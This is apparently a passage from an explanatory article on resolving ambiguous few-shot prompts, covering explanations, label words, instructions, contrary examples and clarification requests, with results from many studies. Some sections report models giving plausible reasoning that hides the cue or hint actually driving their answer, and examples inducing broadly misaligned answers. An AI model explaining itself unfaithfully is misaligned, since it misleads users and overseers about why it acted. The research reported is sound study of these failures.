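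The human explanations did badly because many of them only restated the input, and the models did the same. In one test item, the first sentence said that none of them supported her and the second said that one of them did. After examples with human-written explanations, Zephyr wrote, "If none of them supported her, then one of them did not support her." This reuses both sentences without comparing them. After examples with model-written explanations, it pointed out that the second sentence contradicted the first. He and colleagues measured much more overlap between explanations and inputs on this test set when the examples had human-written explanations.

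The explanations that GPT-3.5 wrote from an instruction alone had a different fault, which was that they were long, and the models that imitated them contradicted themselves. When He and colleagues asked for shorter ones, average accuracy rose from 46.4% to 56.2% for Mistral, from 58.1% to 62.3% for Zephyr and from 58.8% to 63.4% for Vicuna. All three models then did better than they had with human explanations. Three of four raters, all of them authors of the paper, had preferred GPT-3.5's explanations to the human ones, so how much readers like an explanation is a poor guide to how well it works in a prompt.

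Having a model write the explanations brings back the original problem when the labels are ambiguous. If a model is asked why a favourable film review has the label 1, "it is favourable" and "it is about a film" are equally good answers. The model will probably give the reason that matches its default rule, and the prompt will then teach that rule more strongly than before. He et al. avoided this by telling GPT-3.5 what the task was and, in the best version, showing it explanations written by people who knew the rule. A prompt writer who skips both steps needs to check that each generated explanation names the intended feature.

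### Mismatched explanations

The gains could have come from the extra text alone, or from having the model write a sentence before answering. He and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5-turbo with two controls. In one, they shuffled the model-written explanations so that each example had another example's explanation. In the other, they attached human-written explanations taken at random from the training data. In both cases, accuracy was well below what it was with no explanations.

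Extra text therefore does not help by itself, and neither does having the model write an arbitrary sentence before it answers. But the controls cannot separate the effect of naming the feature in the examples from the effect of the model's own reasoning, because a prompt full of irrelevant reasons also teaches the model to write irrelevant reasons before it answers.

He and colleagues also compared examples from different sources, which helps show how closely a model ties its rule to the source. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo on the first round of ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models. Without explanations, accuracy was 62.4% with examples from ANLI itself and 52.6% with examples from SNLI. With explanations, it was 68.5% and 65.0%, so the gap between the two sources fell from about 10 points to 3.5.

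Picking examples similar to each query lowered performance, much as it did in Fan and colleagues' tests on Yelp reviews. Three selection methods, used without explanations, lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's average on the adversarial sentence pairs from 61.4% to between 56.0% and 59.5%. Eight random examples with explanations raised it to 69.8%.

### Explaining every possible label

Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, extended the method by giving each example a reason for every possible label, including the wrong ones. In one example, the text says that a press association's members consist of more than 300 student publications, media teams and broadcast programmes, and the question is whether it follows that the association has over 300 members. The reason for "follows" is that the text gives that number. The reason for "neither" is that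 the text gives no exact membership figure, and the reason for "contradicts" is that the members are organisations, not individuals. The correct label, "follows", comes last. On a new input, the model writes a reason for each label and then picks the label with the most valid reason.

GPT-4o wrote the explanations for the eight examples in each prompt. The table gives the simple mean of the published accuracy scores (%) on eight adversarial test sets, and accuracy on SNLI, which resembles the examples.

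| Model | Adversarial: none | Adversarial: correct label explained | Adversarial: all labels explained | SNLI: none | SNLI: correct label explained | SNLI: all labels explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.3 | 74.5 | 77.2 | 91.0 | 90.0 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.4 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 89.8 | 85.7 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.7 | 71.4 | 75.3 | 87.2 | 84.7 | 84.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.3 | 72.7 | 74.8 | 85.5 | 90.0 | 80.5 |
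| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 58.9 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 59.6 | 63.2 | 66.1 |

Explaining every label raised the adversarial average by 1.9 to 6.6 points over plain examples. It also lowered accuracy on SNLI for four of the five models, by up to 7.1 points. Phi-4 lost 10.4 points on ordinary question pairs while gaining 6.5 on PAWS, the adversarial version of the same task. Honda and Oka suggest that the explanations move the model away from patterns that hold in ordinary data. That would hurt if the new inputs resemble the examples and help if they don't. Phi-4 may also have become more likely to answer "these questions differ" in general, which could produce part of its result because PAWS has many pairs that look alike but mean different things.

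Honda and Oka also ran the comparison that best separates naming the feature from reasoning. They tested GPT-4o on the three rounds of ANLI, and the table gives its mean accuracy (%) across them.

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 examples | 64.4 |
| 32 examples | 64.4 |
| 8 examples, and a request to think step by step | 68.8 |
| 8 examples, correct label explained | 68.2 |
| 8 examples, and a request to consider each label step by step | 68.5 |
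| 8 examples, all labels explained | 70.9 |

Asking GPT-4o to think step by step, with no explanations in the examples, worked as well as giving one explanation per example. On this task, most of the benefit of ordinary explanations therefore seems to have come from the reasoning the model wrote, which it could do without being shown how. Asking it to consider each label added nothing, because it often wrote a single line of reasoning instead. It went through every label reliably only when the examples did. The further gain of 2 to 3 points from those examples is less certain than the gain from reasoning, because it is about the size of the variation between sets of examples.

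Explanations make answers longer and more expensive. With GPT-4o on SNLI, the average answer grew from 3 tokens to 37 with one explanation and 120 with one per label, and the cost per question rose from $0.0009 to $0.0017 and $0.0043, respectively. The method also needs a short, fixed list of labels.

Having the model write out its reasons would expose the ambiguity in the film and restaurant prompt without resolving it. For the pasta review, the model could write that the label might be 1 because the review is favourable, or 0 because it is about a restaurant. No example in the prompt shows that sentiment decides the label when the two reasons conflict, so the prompt writer would still have to show which reason counts.

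### Plausible explanations for accidental patterns

A model can write a convincing explanation even when its answer depends on something else. If an accidental pattern in the examples determines the label, the explanation may only give plausible reasons for that label.

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known demonstration, by Turpin and colleagues in 2023. The prompt contained multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always "(A)", so the examples fit both "choose the correct answer" and "choose (A)". On new questions, the models justified (A) with step-by-step reasoning that did not mention the pattern.

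Chua and colleagues ran two tests of the same kind on GPT-3.5-turbo, each with a disambiguating input as the final question. In one, a black square stood next to the correct answer in every example and next to a wrong answer in the final question. In the other, the model judged whether a bet had been worthwhile, given its odds and payoffs. In the examples, worthwhile bets had always won and poor ones had always lost, but the final bet broke this pattern, for instance by being worthwhile and losing.

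They measured how much more often the model gave the targeted wrong answer when the prompt contained the pattern than when it did not. The increase was 52 percentage points for the squares and 34 for the bets, even though the model reasoned step by step before each answer. Chua and colleagues then read 1,040 responses that had followed a cue, drawn from these two tests and seven other kinds. None of the responses from the square or betting tests mentioned the cue.

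Many of these explanations were also hard to fault. On MMLU questions, 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses gave a biased answer supported by logically valid reasoning. Further training reduced the effect of the squares from 52 to 21 points, but prompt writers usually can't change a model's weights.

These tests varied the accidental pattern but not the explanations in the examples, so they don't show whether a model would ignore the squares if every example gave a reason based on the subject matter. Such reasons seem likely to help, but the squares would still predict every answer, and a model could imitate the style of the reasons while still choosing the marked option.

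Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, repeated the position test on three more recent models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 100 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, each with five options. Each prompt began with three example questions that had answers but no explanations, and the correct answer was always B. The model then wrote one to three sentences of reasoning and gave its answer to a new question. The correct answer to the new question was also B in one condition and a different option in the other.

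The models hardly followed the pattern. They chose B only 1% to 2% of the time when it was wrong, and their accuracy was slightly higher than with examples whose answers were in random positions. No explanation mentioned the position of the answers, according to a program that searched for such phrases and a manual check of 30 responses. Because the pattern had so little effect on the models' choices, this omission is little evidence of the concealment found in the earlier studies.

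Afolabi and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more robust, or that the questions were fairly easy. The pattern was also weak. With five options, three answers in a row share a letter by chance 4% of the time, so ignoring it may have been reasonable. The result is encouraging about the influence of answer position, but it can't show whether a pattern that did sway these models would appear in their explanations.

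A different test in the same study does address that. Afolabi and colleagues removed the examples and added a line stating that a wrong option was correct.

| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

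GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed most of the wrong hints and never mentioned them. Claude mentioned about half, and followed the hints equally often whether it mentioned them or not. A hint stated directly by the user is a much stronger cue than a pattern in the examples, and these models partly learn to follow such statements. Still, something in the prompt can change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation, even in models released in 2025.

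Label bias can produce the same mismatch without a planted cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2026), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues gave 15 models prompts with no examples and asked pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Flash said the Ajay River in India was not south of a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it usually said no again, arguing that the comparison made no sense for places on different continents.

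Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful when the model strongly favoured the same answer to both questions and that answer matched a general tendency towards Yes or No on that type of question. Across 4,834 pairs, the rate of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. They acknowledge that changing the wording may lead a model to recall different facts. However, they also found that the tendency was partly present in the models' internal states before reasoning began, which is evidence against that explanation.

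An explanation that cites the intended feature is therefore weak evidence that the model follows the intended rule. In the film case, a model could choose its labels by topic and still write "the review is favourable" for every favourable film review. Rule accuracy would reveal this because it depends only on the labels.

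## Stating the task in words

An explanation gives the reason for one label at a time. A writer can instead state the task once, in ordinary language, as they would to a colleague. The table shows four ways to do this for the film and restaurant prompt.

| Wording | If sentiment is intended | If topic is intended |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction naming the rule | "Answer 1 if the review is favourable and 0 if it is unfavourable." | "Answer 1 if the review is about a film and 0 if it is about a restaurant." |
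| Instruction naming what to ignore | "Ignore whether the review is about a film or a restaurant." | "Ignore whether the reviewer was pleased." |
| Label words that name the feature | "favourable" and "unfavourable" in place of 1 and 0 | "film" and "restaurant" in place of 1 and 0 |
| Invitation to ask | "If more than one rule fits these examples, ask which one I mean." | The same |

An instruction that states the rule covers every kind of review, including the favourable restaurant reviews and unfavourable film reviews that are missing from the examples. The writer doesn't need to notice that the examples also fit a second rule.

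Telling the model what to ignore is weaker than naming the intended rule, because it excludes only wrong rules the writer has thought of. If the instruction for a sentiment task says only to ignore topic, the examples might still fit a rule based on length, and the model hasn't been told to use sentiment. Such an instruction works better when added to one that names the rule.

Label words can state the task within the examples, as "favourable" and "unfavourable" do for sentiment. For sorting texts by length, the labels could be "short" and "long". Si and colleagues found that instructions and meaningful label words can both influence which rule a model follows, though a strong bias toward one feature is hard to overcome.

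The invitation to ask questions doesn't state a rule, so its wording is the same in both columns. It is useful when the prompt writer suspects that the examples are unclear and someone is available to answer.

### What label words contribute

Models already associate label words with certain meanings, and these associations can outweigh the examples. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Min and colleagues in which random labels in the examples often made little difference to the answers. One explanation is that the models relied on what the labels meant and on the format of the prompt. If so, label words help when their meaning matches the intended rule and do harm when it doesn't. For example, if a writer wants to sort texts by topic but keeps the labels "positive" and "negative" from an earlier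 task, the labels strongly suggest sorting by sentiment.

Meaningful words can also introduce label bias, as "positive" did in Guo and Yuan's tests, so a writer who changes the labels should check for bias again.

Even labels that mean the same thing can lead to different results. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) gave 20 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters the same multiple-choice questions from MMLU, changing only the symbols that marked the options. An instruction told the models to pick one option and reply with its symbol alone. They then repeated the test on 17 of the models, first without the instruction, and then with the instruction but without the option text.

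| Symbols | Accuracy with the instruction (%) | Change without the instruction (points) | Accuracy with blank options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 63.1 | −1.9 | 23.3 |
| A, B, C, D | 42.2 | −5.7 | 13.9 |
| I, II, III, IV | 32.6 | −10.8 | 13.0 |

Random guessing would score 25% on the blank options. Only the numbered version came close to that, although the model just had to name any one of four symbols. Adding three worked examples that showed the required format did not significantly improve the results.

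Much of this is probably a failure of format. Lim and Lim counted an answer as correct only if it was the right symbol and nothing else, so "B. Kidney" scored zero. Phi-3, a small model with 3.8 billion weights, scored 0.03% with letters and 64.4% with numbers on the same questions, a gap that knowledge can't explain. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the label words would avoid part of the problem. Prompt writers who read the model's text instead may find that small models reproduce 1 and 0 most reliably, though these labels give no hint about the rule.

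### Why instruction training matters

A base model has only been pre-trained to continue text. If "Answer 1 if the review is favourable" appears above sixteen examples, the sentence makes some continuations more likely, as any other text in the prompt would. Similar sentences precede matching answers in ordinary documents, so the instruction helps somewhat, but the model's training never specifically rewarded following instructions.

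Instruction training adds many examples of a request followed by a response that fulfils it. Developers often then train the model on which of two responses people preferred. After this training, the most likely continuation of an instruction is usually a response that does what it asks.

The habit doesn't always extend to unusual requests. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) tested five sizes of Alibaba's instruction-trained Qwen3.5. Since all five came from one family, other models might answer differently. They first gave each model an ordinary task, such as classifying the sentiment of a film review, and then asked for something different on the same input, such as the opposite sentiment. The last three columns give the percentage of inputs on which the model still returned the ordinary answer, counting only inputs it got right under the ordinary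 instruction.

| Weights | Film reviews: accuracy on the ordinary task (%) | Film reviews: gave the true sentiment when asked for the opposite | Science questions: chose the right option when asked for a wrong one | Arithmetic: gave the plain answer when asked to double it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8bn | 82.5 | 93.6 | 79.8 | 60.7 |
| 2bn | 84.6 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 21.5 |
| 4bn | 89.1 | 36.8 | 36.1 | 19.9 |
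| 9bn | 90.4 | 49.9 | 20.1 | 5.2 |
| 27bn | 92.0 | 8.6 | 0.5 | 17.7 |

The smallest model classified film reviews almost as well as the 9-billion-weight one, but it nearly always ignored the request for the opposite answer. Its arithmetic figure means little because it solved only about 16 of the 180 problems to begin with. The largest model's 17.7% on arithmetic is more surprising because it solved 97% of the problems.

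Wording mattered most for mid-sized models. Farajidizaji and Raina phrased each request in three ways. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model did not follow the request 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three phrasings, so at least one phrasing worked almost every time and another mostly failed.

Asking for the opposite sentiment is harder than asking for a topic label, because the model must write "positive" for a negative review. The models also had to answer without reasoning first. Still, anyone who wants a small model to label film and restaurant reviews by topic should test whether it does, especially if it labels sentiment by default.

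### Examples that contradict the instruction

In the film prompt, the examples agree with the instruction whether it names sentiment or topic. In other prompts, examples may conflict with the instruction because a writer changed the rule and kept the old examples, or got a label wrong. In a long conversation, the model's earlier answers may also conflict with the instruction if they followed a different rule.

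A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a reader of the prompt thinks the instruction makes the stated rule 1,000 times likelier than a rival, and assumes that one example in ten contains a slip. A contrary example is then nine times likelier under the rival rule than under the stated one. After $N$ of them, the odds in favour of the stated rule are

$$1000 \times \left(\frac{0.1}{0.9}\right)^{N}.$$

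The odds for the instructed rule are 1.4 to 1 after three contrary examples and about 0.15 to 1 after four, so the reader switches rules abruptly. An example that fits both rules doesn't change the odds, so the reviews in the film prompt don't affect the instruction's advantage.

In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) measured when models switch from following an instruction to copying examples that break it. The user's first message gave an instruction for answering every question and asked a factual question. Next came 1 to 50 answers, each to a different question, that the researchers had written in the model's name. All of them broke the instruction in the same way. The model then answered a new question itself. Twelve conversation lengths and 35 sets of questions gave 420 trials for each model and instruction.

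Of the 16 instructions, five required a fixed phrase whatever the question, such as "USA" when all the earlier answers were "EU". Eight required fuller answers, such as a translation into Russian when the earlier answers were in French, or code in JavaScript when they were in Python. Camassa and Shiller added the other three later and tried them on three models. For the first two groups, the table gives how often each of the 13 models followed the instruction and how many contrary answers it took before that rate fell to 50% or less.

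| Model | Fixed phrase: average (%) | Fixed phrase: contrary answers to reach 50% | Fuller answers: average (%) | Fuller answers: contrary answers to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | Never | 70 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89 | 50 | 57 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 16 | 67 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 8 | 62 | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26 | 3 | 32 | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13 | 2 | 54 | 11 |
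| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11 | 2 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10 | 1 | 57 | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8 | 2 | 38 | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4 | 2 | 42 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 1 | 19 | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 1 | 32 | 6 |

With fixed phrases, the models' averages ranged from 1% to 99%. Four of the thirteen models had dropped to 50% or below after one contrary answer, and nine had after three. With fuller answers, the averages ranged from 4% to 70%, and the fall was more gradual. Half of the twelve lengths had eight contrary answers or fewer, so most models' averages would be lower if every length from 1 to 50 counted equally.

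General ability did little to predict the results. For fixed phrases, the rates did not correlate significantly with scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, or IFBench, a test of instruction following. For fuller answers, the correlation with IFBench was 0.55, just short of significance with only 13 models (p = 0.052), so ability may matter somewhat in that case.

### Which instructions held

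The main difference was how varied the answers were. Camassa and Shiller used the three later instructions to check whether models resisted longer because fuller answers made them engage with the question. One asked the model to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", which requires reading the question but produces a one-word answer. Every earlier answer was "economics", which was not a permitted answer. GPT-5.2 followed this instruction 17% of the time and Gemma-3 27B 20%. The other two instructions asked for a few sentences on a random subject, such as animals, while the earlier answers were about geography. GPT-5.2 followed those 79% and 94% of the time, and Gemma about 40%.

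The odds calculation doesn't explain this, since a contrary answer should be equally strong evidence of what the user wants whether it is long or short. Camassa and Shiller suggest that repeated single tokens trigger a simple copying mechanism inside the model.

This is a worry for classification prompts, where the answers are single words. But the contrary answers in the "economics" test were all identical, while the labels in a film prompt alternate between 1 and 0. With no single word to copy, the examples would probably influence the model less.

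The content of the instruction also affected how often models followed it. They followed an instruction to repeat "I love being helpful" in 32% of trials and one to repeat "I hate being helpful" in 18%. The rates were 33% for "The earth is round" and 23% for "The earth is flat". Much of the difference came from Claude Opus 4.6, which followed the instruction in 87% of trials when it agreed with the model's trained values or with fact and in 6% when it didn't. Instructions about sentiment or topic don't conflict with values or fact in this way, but models may follow an instruction for longer when it matches their default rule, for a similar reason.

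Training stage made a modest difference in OLMo 3.1 32B. After supervised training on instructions and responses alone, the model followed fixed-phrase instructions 43% of the time with one contrary answer. Preference training raised that to 85%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning did not raise it further. All three versions had fallen to zero by 16 contrary answers. With 50 contrary answers, Llama 3.3 followed instructions 95% of the time, compared with 49% for Llama 3.1, which is the same size but had less instruction training.

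### Remedies within the prompt

Camassa and Shiller tried explaining the setup to the model. In the longer instruction, they told it that the user had written the earlier answers, that the user would stop doing so at some point, and that the model should then take care to follow the instruction. For the film prompt, the equivalent would be "The labels below come from an earlier task, so follow the rule above."

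Stating the task in words helped five of six models on the "USA" and "EU" test. Gemma-3 12B rose from 14% to 54%, GPT-5.2 from 73% to 90%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash only from 7% to 11%. Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%. The average gain was 8 points, with a confidence interval from −25 to 41. Camassa and Shiller attribute Llama's fall to the small number of trials, 15 at each length, but chance is unlikely to halve a perfect score across several lengths. The extra explanation may have confused a model that was already doing as asked.

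Reasoning before answering helped more. Hermes-4 70B went from 2% to 68% on fixed phrases and from 4% to 60% on fuller answers, and GPT-5.2 rose from 57% to 92% on fuller answers. But reasoning didn't remove the problem. In one trial, Hermes wrote that it should answer "USA" from then on and then answered "EU". In another, 43 French answers conflicted with an instruction to translate into Russian, and Hermes wrote that the user had probably made a mistake in the instruction and wanted French.

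The model's conclusion was wrong but reasonable, because someone who asks for Russian and then accepts 43 French translations without complaint may well want French. A model that never revised its reading of the instruction would also get the task wrong when the mistake was in the instruction.

The position of the rule may also matter. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) put two incompatible requirements into one instruction and found that models more often satisfied the later one. This suggests repeating the rule after the examples, just before the new input, although the study tested conflicts between written requirements, not between a rule and examples.

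### A ranking instead of a rule

Examples can also influence answers on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) gave models from the Gemini, Kimi, Grok and Qwen families examples of misaligned answers (ones that go against what developers want) in one narrow area, then asked harmless questions about other things. With 16 examples, between 1% and 24% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the area. Even two examples produced some misaligned answers. Larger models were usually more susceptible, and reasoning did not reliably prevent the effect.

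This looks like another case of examples that fit two rules, since a set of bad answers on one subject fits both "answer badly on this subject" and "answer badly". Afonin and colleagues instead explain it as a conflict between the model's safety aims and its tendency to follow the context. In support, they found that telling models to put safety first reduced misaligned answers, while telling them to put the context first increased them.

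Both instructions tell the model which source to follow when two conflict, but neither describes the task. A writer could add a similar line to any prompt, such as "Where an example disagrees with the instruction, follow the instruction." It would not help with the film prompt, where no example conflicts with the instruction.

### One sentence that changes how a rule is read

Goworek and Dubossarsky showed that far fewer than 50 contrary answers can undo an instruction. They told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to treat one word as if it meant another, then asked it to complete a sentence. For example, if told that "letter" means "mouse", the model should complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter". Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the substituted word from 0% to 59% and cut that of the ordinary word from 18% to 2%.

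They then placed one unexplained sentence between the instruction and the sentence to complete.

| Instruction | Sentence in between | Effect on the instructed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | A letter eats crumbs | Almost none |
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | A mouse eats crumbs | Reversed |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | A letter eats crumbs | Reversed |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | A mouse eats crumbs | Weakened |

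Without an instruction, the sentence in between had almost no effect. The result held for four other phrasings of the instruction on a smaller set of 56 pairs. It comes from one mid-sized model that answered without reasoning first. Goworek and Dubossarsky also note that they asked the model to interpret a word differently but measured which word it produced.

Giving an ordinary word a special meaning in a prompt is risky. Suppose a writer keeps the old labels and adds, "Here 'positive' means that the review is about a film." A restaurant review that mentions "a positive experience" uses the word in its usual sense, which could weaken the definition. Using the label "film" instead removes the need for a definition.

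Mentioning a word also made the model somewhat more likely to produce it where the redefinition did not apply. This is another small reason for a prompt to name the feature that matters instead of the one to ignore.

### What a statement leaves open

The instruction "Answer 1 if the review is favourable and 0 if it is unfavourable" rules out labelling by topic, but it doesn't determine the label for every review. "Lovely room, terrible food" is both favourable and unfavourable, and "Open from noon, seats forty" is neither. The topic rule is also ambiguous for some reviews, such as one of a dinner served during a film screening.

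Words with more than one reading cause a different problem, because the model may not notice the ambiguity. Suppose the instruction is to label positive reviews 1. "Positive" could describe the reviewer's verdict or the mood of the text, and "A bleak, hopeless film, and the best of the year" is positive only in the first sense. The instruction rules out labelling by topic, but if all the favourable examples are cheerful and all the unfavourable ones are gloomy, the examples fit both readings. Adding a gloomy but favourable review labelled 1 would resolve the ambiguity, and so would adding the sentence "Go by the reviewer's verdict, not the mood of the text."

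A prompt can't list every requirement. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks by leaving some out of each prompt and checking whether the outputs met them anyway. Models often met the unstated requirements, but inconsistently, and a new version of a model was more likely to do worse on these than on the stated ones. Stating every requirement in one prompt lowered performance, because the models struggled with long, complicated instructions. It makes sense to spell out the cases that are common or where a mistake would be serious, and leave out the rest.

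Running a prompt several times will not reliably reveal what is missing from it. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) examines programming tasks with incomplete descriptions. For 50.3% to 73.0% of the incomplete tasks in one collection, depending on the benchmark and model, all ten generated programs behaved the same way. The models had settled on one reading, so comparing the programs would not have shown a user that another was possible.

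### Inviting the model to ask

Models rarely ask about unclear or conflicting instructions unless prompted to, even when they can recognise the problem. *ConInstruct* contains instructions with requirements that cannot both hold, such as exactly five sentences and at least ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an F1 score (which combines missed conflicts and false alarms) of 87.3% when asked directly whether an instruction contained a conflict. When it was just given the instructions to carry out, it mentioned the conflict in 45% of cases, and GPT-4o answered without comment in 97.5%. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports the same gap between recognising and asking for ambiguous questions, and found that supplying retrieved documents made models less likely to ask. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people rarely ask about ambiguous wording either, and that reasoning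 models ask more than other models.

A prompt can change this, but not precisely. Before giving the instruction, He and colleagues asked the model to look for conflicts in it and raise any it found. The figures are percentages of 100 instructions.

| Model | One conflict: asked, without the request | One conflict: asked, with the request | No conflict: asked anyway, with the request |
|---|---|---|---|
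| GPT-4o | 1 | 96 | 40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 96 | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 82 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2 | 84 | 22 |

If one instruction in ten contained a conflict, GPT-4o would ask for clarification on 96% of those and 40% of the others, so only about a fifth of its questions would concern a real conflict. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may judge better. He et al. conclude that prompting alone isn't enough. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) takes a similar view and trains a model to ask instead of relying on prompting.

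How much an unnecessary question matters depends on the penalty for asking it. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, set a penalty in a game where models built structures from coloured blocks. Some instructions left out a colour or a number. One speaker left out a detail only when it matched the previous structure. With the other speaker, assuming a match was wrong in eight of twelve cases. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5.

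If $p$ is the chance that the usual assumption is right, guessing earns $20p - 10$ on average and asking earns 5, so asking is better when $p$ is below 0.75. A good player would guess with the reliable speaker and ask the unreliable one. The three models tested (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) reported less confidence with the unreliable speaker but did not ask questions efficiently. Some asked both speakers alike, and others kept guessing. In a pilot with free questions, models asked about nearly every incomplete instruction.

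An unclear rule for labelling reviews is a different case, because one answer settles many inputs. With the same points and $n$ disambiguating reviews, asking once pays when

$$p < 1 - \frac{1}{4n}.$$

For 100 such reviews, the threshold is 0.9975. A needless question does little harm before a large batch, but would soon become annoying before every short request.

The wording of the invitation to ask questions can also limit bad ones. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) gives two versions to test. One shows the model a sample exchange in which it asks a single concrete question, waits for the reply and then answers. For the film prompt, that question could be "Does 1 mean a favourable review or a film review?" The other version explains when to ask and when to answer directly, with good and bad examples.

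A model that must answer with a label from a fixed list can't ask a question. The writer can instead show it the instruction and examples beforehand, without a review to label, and ask which rules fit them.

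## The methods compared on the same ambiguous prompts

Most of the studies described so far tested one remedy at a time, on their own models and data, so their gains do not show which remedy works best. Si and colleagues compared remedies directly on the same two models. They wrote prompts whose examples fitted two features equally well, then tried to steer the models towards one feature or the other using meaningful label words, a written instruction, explanations and disambiguating examples.

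Contextual calibration was applied to every prompt, including the unsteered ones, rather than tested as a competing method. All the figures were therefore measured after a correction for label bias.

### Four tasks and their rival features

Each task came from one or two well-known datasets. The researchers used the dataset's own label as the standard feature and paired it, one at a time, with other features that a user might intend or a model might pick up by accident.

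| Task | Standard feature | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Film and restaurant reviews | Sentiment | Film or restaurant, length, final punctuation mark, the word "food" or "nice", words in capitals |
| Online comments | Toxic or not | Gender, sexuality, religion or race mentioned, length, words in capitals |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | Whether the second sentence follows from the first | Genre, length, negation words, word overlap |
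| Questions about a passage (BoolQ) | Answer yes or no | Question word, word overlap, comparison question or not, passage length |

Every unsteered prompt had sixteen examples in random order, eight in which both features pointed to the label 1 and eight in which both pointed to 0. The test set had 1,200 disambiguating inputs, half of each kind, so a model with no preference would score 50% on either feature. The results are averages over three random draws of examples.

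They ran the tests in January 2023 on the base version of GPT-3 (davinci) and the instruction-trained text-davinci-002.

### The models' defaults

The table gives rule accuracy (%) for the standard feature when nothing in the prompt favoured it.

| Task | Base GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 89.3 | 97.3 |
| Comments | 45.8 | 45.9 |
| Sentence pairs | 31.9 | 66.1 |
| Questions | 38.2 | 73.4 |

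Both models usually labelled reviews by sentiment. When the examples also fit a rule based on length, punctuation, capitals or a single word, base GPT-3 followed sentiment at least 92% of the time and text-davinci-002 at least 97.8%. But base GPT-3 had almost no preference on the film and restaurant prompt.

On sentence pairs and questions, base GPT-3 mostly followed surface features, while text-davinci-002 mostly followed the standard label. Base GPT-3 labelled sentence pairs by genre 88.5% of the time, although the standard task was to judge whether one sentence followed from the other. Si and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002 had seen similar tasks during instruction training.

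Neither model had a clear preference on the comments on average, but base GPT-3 leaned toward capital letters, which it followed 67.6% of the time, and length, which it followed 63.4% of the time.

### What each method changed

The researchers applied the four methods separately and never combined them. If a writer wanted the reviews labelled by length, the prompts changed as follows:

- Label words: each example had the question "Length?" and the answer "short" or "long" in place of 1 or 0.
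- Instruction: a paragraph at the top told the model to judge whether the review was longer than 40 words, and which number to give.
- Explanations: each example had a fixed sentence before its label, such as "The review is shorter than 40 words."
- Disambiguating examples: eight of the sixteen examples became ones on which length and sentiment disagreed, with the label following length.

The next table shows the baseline rule accuracy (%) for the intended feature and the percentage-point change under each method, averaged over features and datasets. The figures for the standard feature exclude reviews because both models already followed sentiment very closely.

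| Method | Base GPT-3, towards the standard feature | text-davinci-002, towards the standard feature | Base GPT-3, towards the other feature | text-davinci-002, towards the other feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Half the examples disambiguating | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

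Steering text-davinci-002 away from the standard feature produced the biggest gains. Explanations did best there, and label words and instructions were practically tied.

The gains look large partly because text-davinci-002 started well below chance. Disambiguating examples raised its accuracy from 30.5% to only 51.6%. Random answers would have scored 50%, so it could have gained 19.5 points without any preference for the intended feature. Label words and the instruction raised accuracy to about 55%, and explanations raised it to 64.3%.

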